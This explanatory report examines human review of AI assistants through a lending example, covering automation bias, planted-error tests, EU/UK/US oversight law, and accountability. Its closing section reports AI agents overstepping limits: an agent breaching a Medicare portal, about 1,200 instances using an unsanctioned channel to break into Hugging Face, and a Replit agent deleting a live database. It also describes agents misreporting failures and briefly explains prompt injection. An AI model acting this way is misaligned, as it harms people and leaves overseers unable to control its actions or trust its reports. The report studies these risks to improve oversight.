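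Other studies look at people who may never acquire the skill. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 mostly junior engineers did exercises with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner (not a statistically significant difference) and scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz immediately afterwards. The trial measured learning in one session, so it doesn't show whether experts lose skills they already have. Some junior recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) feared that they could no longer do parts of their job without AI.

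For a lender, new officers may be the bigger worry. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, analyst Fern Halper makes a similar point about call centres, where junior staff hand routine work to AI agents and so don't learn enough about the process to resolve the exceptions the agents pass back.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They blame current design for much of this. Agents produce long records of their activity at their own pace, while the user waits for the next request and gradually loses track of the work. Users get less practice at looking for evidence or considering alternatives, which are skills they need when something goes wrong.

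They also describe a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. Developers can use people's approvals to train or evaluate an agent. Tired reviewers approve explanations that read smoothly, so training may favour confident, easily skimmed answers, which make the next reviewer less careful.

One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their evidence of harm includes users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, but neither shows that experienced reviewers catch fewer errors over time. The objection therefore remains open, at least on the size of the effect.

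Others think the problem is the tools, and that better explanations and records will solve it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and the maze studies support the idea that easier checking helps. But explanations can be wrong or anchor a reviewer's judgment, and a better interface can't shorten an officer's shift or make up for not knowing the policy.

The third objection is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences can reward agreeable, confident answers that discourage checking. The loan example is another reason to doubt the objection, because even an assistant that does exactly what the lender wants can't apply an exception it never received.

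This position paper reports no experiment of its own, so its main claim is a plausible hypothesis with partial support. Its list of remedies is useful even if the effect is small.

### Caseloads, rotation and training

Many of these remedies change the reviewer's job rather than the interface. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between versions of a task with and without AI. They also recommend separating reviewers from people who benefit when an output is approved. These measures have a clear advantage because they don't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired.

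Direct tests of caseload limits with AI assistants are hard to find. The best indirect evidence for a limit is that Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. A limit would help if fatigue caused the decline, but much less if the testers had learned to expect harmless prompts. Cutting each officer's load from 50 files a day to 30 would also be expensive, because it would require two-thirds more officers.

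Rotating reviewers onto unassisted work costs less and also addresses skill loss. An officer could decide two or three files a day with the assistant turned off. *AI as Teammate* calls restoring practice, in principle, the most straightforward remedy for lost skill. The lender could also use these files to see how well its officers decide alone.

Training with known-wrong cases should teach officers what the assistant's mistakes look like. For example, a trainer could give them the refusal that missed Section 4.2, let them approve or reject it, and then explain the answer. The evidence for training in general is not encouraging, since wrong advice still seemed to mislead the doctors in Pakistan who had AI training. Practice on specific errors might work better. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave all their participants practice mazes with AI errors and feedback, and people still accepted wrong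 suggestions afterwards. The studies can't show whether the practice helped, because everyone had it.

### How a lender could test its own officers

A lender can plant errors in the work its officers review and count how many they catch, without waiting for better research. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest giving a reviewer who misses one a break, a different task or retraining.

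**How many to plant.** With *n* planted errors and a catch rate *c*, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*)

If officers catch 70% of planted errors, the margin of error is 20 percentage points with 20 planted errors, 9 points with 100, and 4.5 points with 400. Suppose ten officers handle 10,000 files a month. A hundred planted errors would be 1% of the files and would give a reasonable estimate for the team, but they would not be enough to rank the officers, who would get about ten each. An officer who catches 70% in the long run could easily catch four of ten one month and nine the next.

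Comparing two screens takes more planted errors. The lender would need about 80 per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, and about 290 per screen for a rise from 70% to 80%.

Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble the assistant's real errors, including omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. No human reviewers took part, but people probably find omissions difficult too, so a lender that planted only wrong sums would overestimate how many of the assistant's errors its officers catch.

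Where the errors are planted also matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across everything that AI agents produce, then counting those that neither the automatic monitors nor the human staff catch. It notes that no AI company has published a comparable test of the staff who back up its monitors. At the lender, an error planted before the confidence filter would count as missed if the filter accepted the file and no officer saw it.

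For each planted error, the lender should record its type, whether the officer stopped it, and the officer's reason, since an officer can reject a file for the wrong reason. The lender should also record the time spent, the number of files the officer had already reviewed that day, and whether the officer opened the policy. The software must block every planted letter from going out and restore the correct recommendation immediately, so that the test doesn't harm any applicant.

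The lender also needs to know the assistant's real error rate, to compare it with how often officers override the assistant. An experienced colleague could decide 400 randomly chosen files, including some that officers overrode, without seeing the earlier answers. If this audit finds that 20 of the assistant's recommendations (5%) were wrong, the month's 10,000 files probably contain about 500 errors, give or take 200.

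Suppose officers overrode 400 recommendations that month. If they stopped only 40% of the planted errors, they probably stopped about 200 of the 500 real ones, and their other 200 overrides rejected sound recommendations. The lender would end up with 300 missed errors and 200 new ones, the same total as with no review, even though an override rate of 4% looks about right beside an error rate of 5%.

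Real errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, offers a way to check:

ratio = miss rate on the machine's own errors / miss rate on independently planted errors

A ratio of 1 means reviewers miss real and planted errors equally often. Suppose officers missed 15 of the 20 real errors in the audit (75%) and 60% of the planted ones. The ratio is then 1.25, so the test with planted errors understates how often officers miss real ones.

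| For 10,000 files with 500 errors and 400 overrides | Using the planted catch rate (40%) | Using the audited catch rate (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped | 200 | 125 |
| Errors missed | 300 | 375 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 200 | 275 |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 500 | 650 |

Twenty real errors are too few to distinguish 25% from 40% with confidence, so the lender should combine several months of audits before acting on the difference. It can also re-examine a sample of overrides to measure directly how many were mistaken. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's output first is no longer independent of it, so a high ratio may reflect that reading order as well as badly chosen planted errors.

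### Workarounds and recognisable plants

People may avoid extra steps, as Claude Code users often did with permission prompts. In the meal experiment, the more participants trusted and liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An officer who must record a judgment before seeing the recommendation could type "decline" every time and change it afterwards.

The lender can detect that workaround, because the first answers would arrive within seconds and hardly vary. It can prevent some of it by having officers judge first only on the files where a mistake would do the most harm. If judging first adds a minute per file, doing so on ten files adds ten minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes for all files. Officers also need a lower target on days with more checking, or they will make up the time elsewhere.

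Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. If every planted error is a wrong total in a file from a closed branch, officers will soon stop those files and learn nothing about the rest. To prevent this, the lender can copy errors from past audits, vary them, and stop using any that officers have seen. If officers catch a larger share of planted errors while audits find as many missed errors as before, Ghanem's ratio will rise, a sign that officers are recognising the test.

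Officers who know that planted errors exist may check every file more carefully. They may also override sound recommendations to be safe, so the lender has to keep counting false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being informative once it becomes a target. Dan Leiva, an AI adviser quoted by TechTarget, insists that reviewers must be able to object without penalty. Officers would have much less reason to share lists of the planted errors if the lender used the results to fix screens, searches and caseloads than if it tied pay to the catch rate.

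## What does the law require of human review?

The main laws on human review regulate who reviews, what power the reviewer has, and what an applicant can demand after a refusal. They don't set a minimum catch rate. The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their use, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulates the use of personal data. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions already applies. The AI Act's rules on human oversight of credit decisions start on 2 December 2027. The lender in the example works in pounds, so UK law applies to it first, but suppose it also lends to consumers in Ireland.

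### What providers must build and deployers must staff

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. It divides oversight between the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

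Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. The loan assistant's provider would presumably have to explain that the search can miss a relevant passage. The officer would then know that an answer might be missing something, but wouldn't know that the missing passage was Section 4.2.

Reviewers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. A "disagree" button that only records a comment would not meet this requirement. A "cancel" button that holds back a refusal letter but still lets the assistant close the file would be hard to defend unless the reviewer could also stop the whole task.

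Article 14 also names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a statute. The provider must enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, particularly when the system gives recommendations. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether the Act should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. Their doubt is well founded, since wrong advice still seemed to mislead the doctors in Pakistan who had AI training. Even if a provider put a warning about automation bias on every screen, the officer might approve as many wrong refusals as before.

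The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the lender, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time or independence, although "support" could include enough time to open the policy. It also lets the lender organise its own resources, so it sets no limit on caseloads. One reviewer is enough for a loan, because Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces.

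The lender must also make sure that input data under its control is relevant to the system's purpose. This duty probably covers the policy documents in the index, so leaving last year's policy there could breach the Act. If the lender has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

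Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep them with the records financial law already requires, and meet the general monitoring duty by following their existing rules on internal governance. The logs could show that an officer approved a refusal at 10:42, but not whether the officer noticed any errors. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often assume that an organisational chart is enough evidence of oversight. A lender would have better evidence if it kept training records, examples of overrides and the results of its tests with planted errors.

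### When a general copilot becomes high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. One is evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, as opposed to companies, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. A copilot's classification depends on its intended purpose, and one sold for writing emails and searching documents isn't obviously a credit tool.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to identify that purpose. A general system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service excluding those uses is not enough if the provider's advertising shows the system assessing borrowers.

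If all of Microsoft's materials are consistent with its advice against using Cowork for credit decisions, the product's intended purpose probably doesn't include lending. But under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. A lender that set up Cowork to assess applicants might therefore have to meet the design requirements of Article 14, even though it didn't build the software.

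The law is less clear about a single officer who pastes a bank statement into a general copilot and asks for an opinion. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

Adding human review does not change a system's high-risk classification under the EU AI Act. The European Commission writes that a provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The Act requires human oversight because a system is high-risk, so having that oversight can't be a reason to treat the system as low-risk.

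A provider can exempt a listed system that only does limited work, such as preparing material for a later assessment. Under the draft, a tool that gives an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines could qualify because it does not evaluate the case, but a tool that makes a specific recommendation can't. The loan assistant would qualify if it only found policy sections, but not if it also recommended "decline".

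The exemption for search is less convincing when applied to the loan. It is based on the assumption that preparatory output has very little effect on the assessment, yet the wrong refusal began with a search that dropped Section 4.2. Elsewhere in the draft, a tool that sorts visa files qualifies for a similar exemption only if it doesn't filter out or hide documents. A search that keeps five passages and drops the sixth filters out text in much the same way, so a regulator could reasonably question the exemption even for an assistant that only searches.

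**Profiling.** The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their economic situation or reliability. The loan assistant does this when it reads an applicant's bank statements to judge affordability, so it would be ineligible on this ground too.

The lender also can't avoid the rules by splitting the system into separate modules that search, calculate and send letters. If their combined output materially influences the decision, the Commission treats them as one system. It applies the same principle to agents.

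Recruitment and the pricing of life or health insurance are on the high-risk list. The draft excludes the handling of health insurance claims, loans to companies, and special loans such as those for travel. Choosing a supplier isn't on the list either. A company may therefore face strict oversight duties for a small consumer loan but none under these provisions when it chooses a supplier for a contract worth millions.

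The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Why the duties start in December 2027

The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit assessment. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

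Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for providers, and were still working on the rest.

The Act presumes that a system built to the standards complies with the corresponding requirements. Without a standard for oversight, providers have to work out for themselves what "effectively overseen" means. Regulators could use the delay to decide whether providers should have to test reviewers with realistic errors. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already issued a guideline on Article 14.

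Some recent publications still give the old date. Chaturvedi and colleagues, for instance, write that the high-risk obligations have applied since August 2026. A compliance officer who checked that citation would not catch the error, because the cited passage gives the same wrong date.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

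The leading judgment is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her credit score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

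The Court tested the score against three conditions:

- **There must be a decision.** The Court read this term broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA produced the score automatically by profiling.
- **The effect must be legal or similarly significant.** The German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

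The CJEU therefore held that the score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it. It reasoned that if only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally didn't have the information.

In principle, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The prohibition applies even if the person never invokes it. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

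The company must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case in which a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that such a customer is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

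If an explanation of that kind showed the loan applicant that the 42% included £180 a month for a car loan, the applicant could reply that only two payments were left. That would give the officer a reason to look for an exception, which the assistant's two citations, though accurate, did not provide.

### Does a quick approval avoid Article 22?

The lender could argue that its refusals aren't solely automated because an officer approves every one. Two counterarguments are available to the applicant.

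The first reading is that SCHUFA applies directly, so the assistant's recommendation already counts as the decision if officers nearly always follow it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment this way, noting that people at the banks may have been involved but followed the score in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this finding of fact is why the score counted as a decision.

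The lender could reply that its case differs from SCHUFA, which involved an agency, a bank and a customer. The Court worried that splitting the process between two companies would leave the customer without legal protection. Here a single lender runs the assistant, makes the decision and holds all the information. The Court also didn't specify how much involvement by a bank employee would have been enough, so it is uncertain whether the judgment covers recommendations made inside one company.

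The second argument, which doesn't depend on SCHUFA, is that the officer's refusal is the decision but the officer's part in it was only a formality. European data protection authorities took this position in their guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018. They require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

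Counting how often reviewers agree with the assistant can't settle either argument, because even perfect reviewers would confirm almost every refusal from an assistant that is rarely wrong. The speed of a review isn't decisive either, because an officer who knows the policy could properly confirm a refusal in a minute if repayments came to 90% of the applicant's income.

The lender would need to show what its officers do, and its records from tests with planted errors would help. If officers approve within seconds, never open the policy and miss most planted errors, the lender will struggle to show that a person made the decision. The refusal probably falls outside Article 22 if an officer really reassesses the file, but probably not if the officer quickly approves the refusal out of habit.

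Consumers in the EU also have a newer right that applies even if automated processing isn't the sole basis for a decision. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. The consumer can obtain an explanation, give their view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. An Irish applicant should therefore have these rights however carefully the officer checked the file.

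### The UK, California, Colorado and Singapore

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

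To be meaningfully involved under the Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection, reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider the other available information, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. An officer who only reads "decline, 42%" and clicks to accept it would probably not be meaningfully involved.

British law is now less strict than EU law on solely automated decisions with significant effects. It generally allows them if the company informs the people affected and lets them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership. Lenders may run into these limits because bank statements can show payments to a clinic or a union.

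California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A tool falls outside them only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A reviewer who approves an output within seconds hasn't done that analysis, even if they have the knowledge and authority.

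Where the rules apply, the business generally has to give notice before using the tool, offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human, and explain on request how it used the tool. Many consumer lenders will be largely unaffected, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy statute.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that make a decision and those whose output is only a substantial factor in one, so an officer's approval would not by itself have removed a loan from its scope. The Act would have let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, leaving time for another session to amend it, so a lender there should check the current statute before relying on a description of the 2024 version.

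Singapore's government published a model governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary and is the only one of these instruments written specifically for agents. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can do, choose the points at which a person must approve an action, particularly a high-stakes or irreversible one, and check that this oversight keeps working. For the lender, sending the refusal letter would be an obvious approval point.

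| Rule | Who reviews | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the company should be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 for credit) | Staff with competence, training, authority and support | Understand, override, reverse and stop the system | Suitable staff, monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person acting for the company, after an automated decision | Reconsider the decision after hearing the applicant | That a person really decided, or that an exception and its safeguards applied |
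| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A person meaningfully involved beforehand, or one available afterwards | Weigh the evidence and change the decision | That the involvement was meaningful, or that the safeguards were in place |
| California's rules (from January 2027) | A person who can interpret the output | Analyse the output and other information, and change the decision | That the reviewer did this, or that the company met the duties for automated decisions |
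| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | People assigned to chosen approval points | Approve or stop important actions | That the oversight still works in practice |

The UK and California tests depend on what the reviewer contributed to a particular decision, while Articles 14 and 26 mainly concern the tools and staff in place before anyone makes a decision. A lender with a well-designed screen and a well-trained officer could therefore still fail the UK or California test if the officer is too busy to review a decision properly.

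### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks laws like these can do harm even when organisations follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that people be free to override the algorithm, and others required meaningful human involvement.

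Green cites evidence that most people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and don't get much better at telling the two apart when given explanations. Green argues that the policies nevertheless let agencies and vendors present a flawed algorithm as safe because a person has the final say. This false assurance helps to legitimise a system that the agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. Oversight also lets the people who chose the system shift blame to the reviewer.

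Later evidence, including the experiment with hiring and lending professionals and Anthropic's test with a dangerous command, mostly supports the starting point. Some of the radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnoses did much better, so human review doesn't always fail. But legislators can't assume that a typical reviewer will do as well as a radiologist who can see the scan.

The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, since that would require showing that organisations adopt worse systems because they expect a reviewer to catch the errors. There is at least some sign of this attitude. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker named Walter, who complained that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it. This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to the policies Green describes, because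 the Act also sets requirements for accuracy and data quality, and under the Commission's draft, human review alone does not lower a system's classification.

### What review offers besides catching errors

One reply to Green is that catching errors is only part of the purpose of review. An applicant may also want someone to listen, explain the refusal and take responsibility for it. Even a reviewer who often misses errors could do these things.

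This reply is strongest for review after a complaint. When first checking the refusal, the officer saw nothing on the screen to suggest an exception. If the applicant then writes "my car loan ends in two months", the officer has something specific to check. The experiments on automation bias mostly tested people who had only the machine's advice and the original case, so they may underestimate how well reviewers do when they also hear from the person affected.

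However, complaints reveal only some of the errors. Many applicants won't contest a refusal that looks correct, and those with the least time or confidence may be the least likely to complain. An explanation copied from the assistant is little use, because it would leave out Section 4.2 as well. Naming a responsible officer doesn't help much if that officer had forty seconds for the review and no power to fix the search.

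Green wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency must justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the system. Green doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

A private lender has no equivalent of democratic approval, but a financial regulator could examine the evidence instead. The lender could first run its planted-error test on past applications, and send out real refusals only if its officers and the assistant together did well enough.

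The main objection to this proposal is that if officers make more mistakes alone than with the assistant, a long approval process leaves applicants with the worse system in the meantime. Decisions made with the assistant should therefore be compared with the lender's current decisions, including any bias in them, rather than with those of a perfect reviewer. This objection affects how high to set the standard, but the lender would still need to measure its officers' decisions with and without the assistant to know which system is worse.

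## Who is responsible when an assistant acts, and which risks remain?

Suppose the officer approves the refusal. The assistant emails the letter, writes "refused: unaffordable" in the applicant's record and closes the file. That night the lender's credit card system, which turns down anyone refused a loan in the past six months, reads the record. A week later the applicant asks for a card and gets an automatic refusal. The officer approved only the letter, but the applicant has now been refused two kinds of credit because a search dropped Section 4.2.

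### What one approval leaves open

If the assistant works through the officer's login, it can open every customer file and change every record that the officer can. The officer needs that access because customers call about many different accounts, but the assistant needs only one applicant's file and the policy. An approval prompt about the letter doesn't show the officer how much else the assistant can reach. If the assistant records the refusal against the wrong customer, the database will accept it, because the officer has permission to edit that record too.

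An assistant with broad access can also do more harm when a document misleads it. A retrieved document can contain instructions that redirect the model to a different task, an attack known as prompt injection, and the person approving the letter may see no sign of it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents using public information up to the end of 2025. Eight had known security incidents or reported security concerns, and two of the five agents that work through a web browser had documented vulnerabilities to prompt injection.

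The refusal also spreads. The card system reads "refused: unaffordable" without the 42%, the list of debts or the policy section, so nobody who looks at the card decision can see what went wrong with the loan. If the lender later discovers the mistake, it has to correct every copy. Suppose staff correct each copy with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that they correct all *k* copies is

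*r*ᵏ

With four copies and a 90% chance for each, that is only about 66%.

If the applicant applies again next year, the search could retrieve the record of the old refusal, and the assistant could cite it as a reason for caution. An officer who opened that citation would find a real refusal that a colleague had approved.

Software usually treats a change to a record as reversible because somebody can change it back. In this case, the change was reversible only until the card system read the record. Restoring the record after that doesn't withdraw the card refusal.

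The officer may also not find out that a step failed. Suppose the email bounces but the assistant reports "letter sent, record updated, file closed". The applicant waits for an answer that the lender believes it has given. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures, and other research in which the reasoning an agent displayed did not reflect what drove its actions. More careful approval wouldn't help with the bounced email, because the failure happened after the officer approved the letter.

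The lender needs a record of each step to find out later what happened. Ten of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined gave detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users who had reached a usage limit. For many business agents, it was unclear from public documents whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Some vendors may offer more than they document, and products have changed since 2025, so a lender should ask its vendor instead of relying on these counts.

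Even a detailed log can start too late to show what went wrong. If it begins with the prompt the model received, it contains Section 4.1 and the bank statements, and the refusal looks reasonable. An investigator would find the cause only if the log also listed the passages the search ranked and then dropped.

### Three incidents

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body before it retrieved public and non-public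 data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information, or deleted any data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Nobody could have watched that many runs or approved each step. But the failed attempt on the first body's data was a warning that software could have detected. If an automatic rule had paused the agent then, a person could have decided whether to let it continue before it turned to Medicare. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

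A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a Fortune commentary, *When the machine should stop and call a human*, Bolling (2026) writes that roughly 1,200 instances of a system found an unsanctioned way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The breach ran for three days before OpenAI's security team realised that its own agents were responsible.

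Reading the messages would have been an impractical way to stop this. At ten seconds per message, one person would need about 194 hours to read them all, far more than the 72 hours in three days. A person could have acted much sooner on an alert that the agents were communicating through an unauthorised channel.

Both incidents show how far an agent can go and how long its operator may take to notice. But because they happened in OpenAI's own training or testing, they don't measure how often office assistants do such things.

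A case from July 2025 is closer to ordinary business use. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no more changes. It then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin posted about the episode as it unfolded, and Replit's chief executive apologised and announced a separation between test and live databases.

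Lemkin had already given the right instruction, but nothing in the software enforced it. A confirmation prompt that named the live database and the deletion would have given him a specific action to refuse. After the deletion, his best protection was to try the restore function himself rather than rely on the agent's account of what was possible.

### Who controls which part

Chaturvedi and colleagues divide the people involved with a language model into four groups. Providers supply the model, integrators build the search, prompts and tools around it, deployers set policy and place the system in a workflow, and overseers watch over its use. One organisation can belong to several groups. For example, a lender that builds its own document index is both an integrator and a deployer. Inside the lender, it also helps to distinguish the manager who set up the work from the officer who reviews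 the file.

| Party | What it controls | What it could have done about Section 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model and its updates | Train the model to ask about exceptions before it applies a limit |
| Integrator | The index, the search and the tools | Keep a rule and its exceptions together in the index |
| Manager | Caseloads, permissions and approval points | Test the assistant on files with exceptions before letting it send letters |
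| Officer | Approval of this letter | Remember the exception, or read further in the policy |

Of the four, the officer had the least control but the last chance to stop the letter. The other three could have prevented the same mistake in every similar file.

Responsibility is hard to divide partly because each party sees only some of the system. Staufer and colleagues describe agents that a business sets up on a vendor's platform, such as HubSpot's Breeze. The vendor can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. Updates can also change the system after the parties have agreed on their duties. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that the system a regulator inspects may therefore not be the one running a week later.

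Vendors often leave the checking to the customer. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use for individuals, for example, required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review as appropriate, before using or sharing it. The terms also barred users from relying on output about a person to make credit decisions. Platforms for building agents, including those from Salesforce and Zapier, generally offered optional safety modules and little information about built-in protections, according to Staufer and colleagues. Business platforms also tended to leave it to the customer to tell people they were dealing with an AI.

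Some of this division makes sense. No model provider knows what the lender's Section 4.2 allows, so the lender has to check how the assistant applies it. It makes less sense when the check needs information only the vendor has, such as how the search ranked the passages. Mitchell and colleagues argue that vendors and guidelines now leave oversight almost entirely to users, telling them to "audit" outputs and "double-check" for mistakes when the tools for doing so are virtually absent.

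A contract between the vendor and the lender mainly settles which of them pays when something goes wrong. The lender refused the loan, so it still has to answer to the applicant, who never signed the contract. That includes answering under the statutory duties on human review, whatever the lender can later recover from the vendor.

A manager can do the same thing inside the company with a memo that makes officers "responsible for verifying all AI output". If officers still have fifty files a day, the memo shifts the blame for wrong refusals to them but doesn't make wrong refusals less likely.

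### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system that they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person is harmed while the technology and the organisation behind it appear sound.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The valve's light in the control room showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close. The operators concluded that the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling, and they received much of the public blame. An assistant's "letter sent" message could similarly mislead an officer if it means only that the assistant called the email tool.

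If the applicant complains about the refusal, the lender's investigators will find the officer's name, the time of approval and two accurate citations. They are less likely to find that the officer had only forty seconds for the file, or that the search dropped the exception. They might reprimand the officer and close the case. That would be unfair to the officer and leave the search unfixed, so another officer would soon approve the same mistake.

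Elish built the concept from a few famous accidents, which can't show how often organisations treat reviewers this way. Courts sometimes look closely at what each person controlled, as the judge in the Delaware case did when deciding not to fine the local counsel.

There is also a good case for naming a responsible person. If nobody has to answer for the refusal, the officer can blame the assistant, the manager can blame the officer, and the vendor can cite its terms of use. The applicant needs somebody who can reopen the file, and the lender needs somebody who will lose something if the errors continue. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that deployments routinely lack a named accountable actor, a record of how an output was produced, and a defined way to correct it. Some reviewers also deserve blame, like the lawyer in *Farris*, who had time to check the brief's sources.

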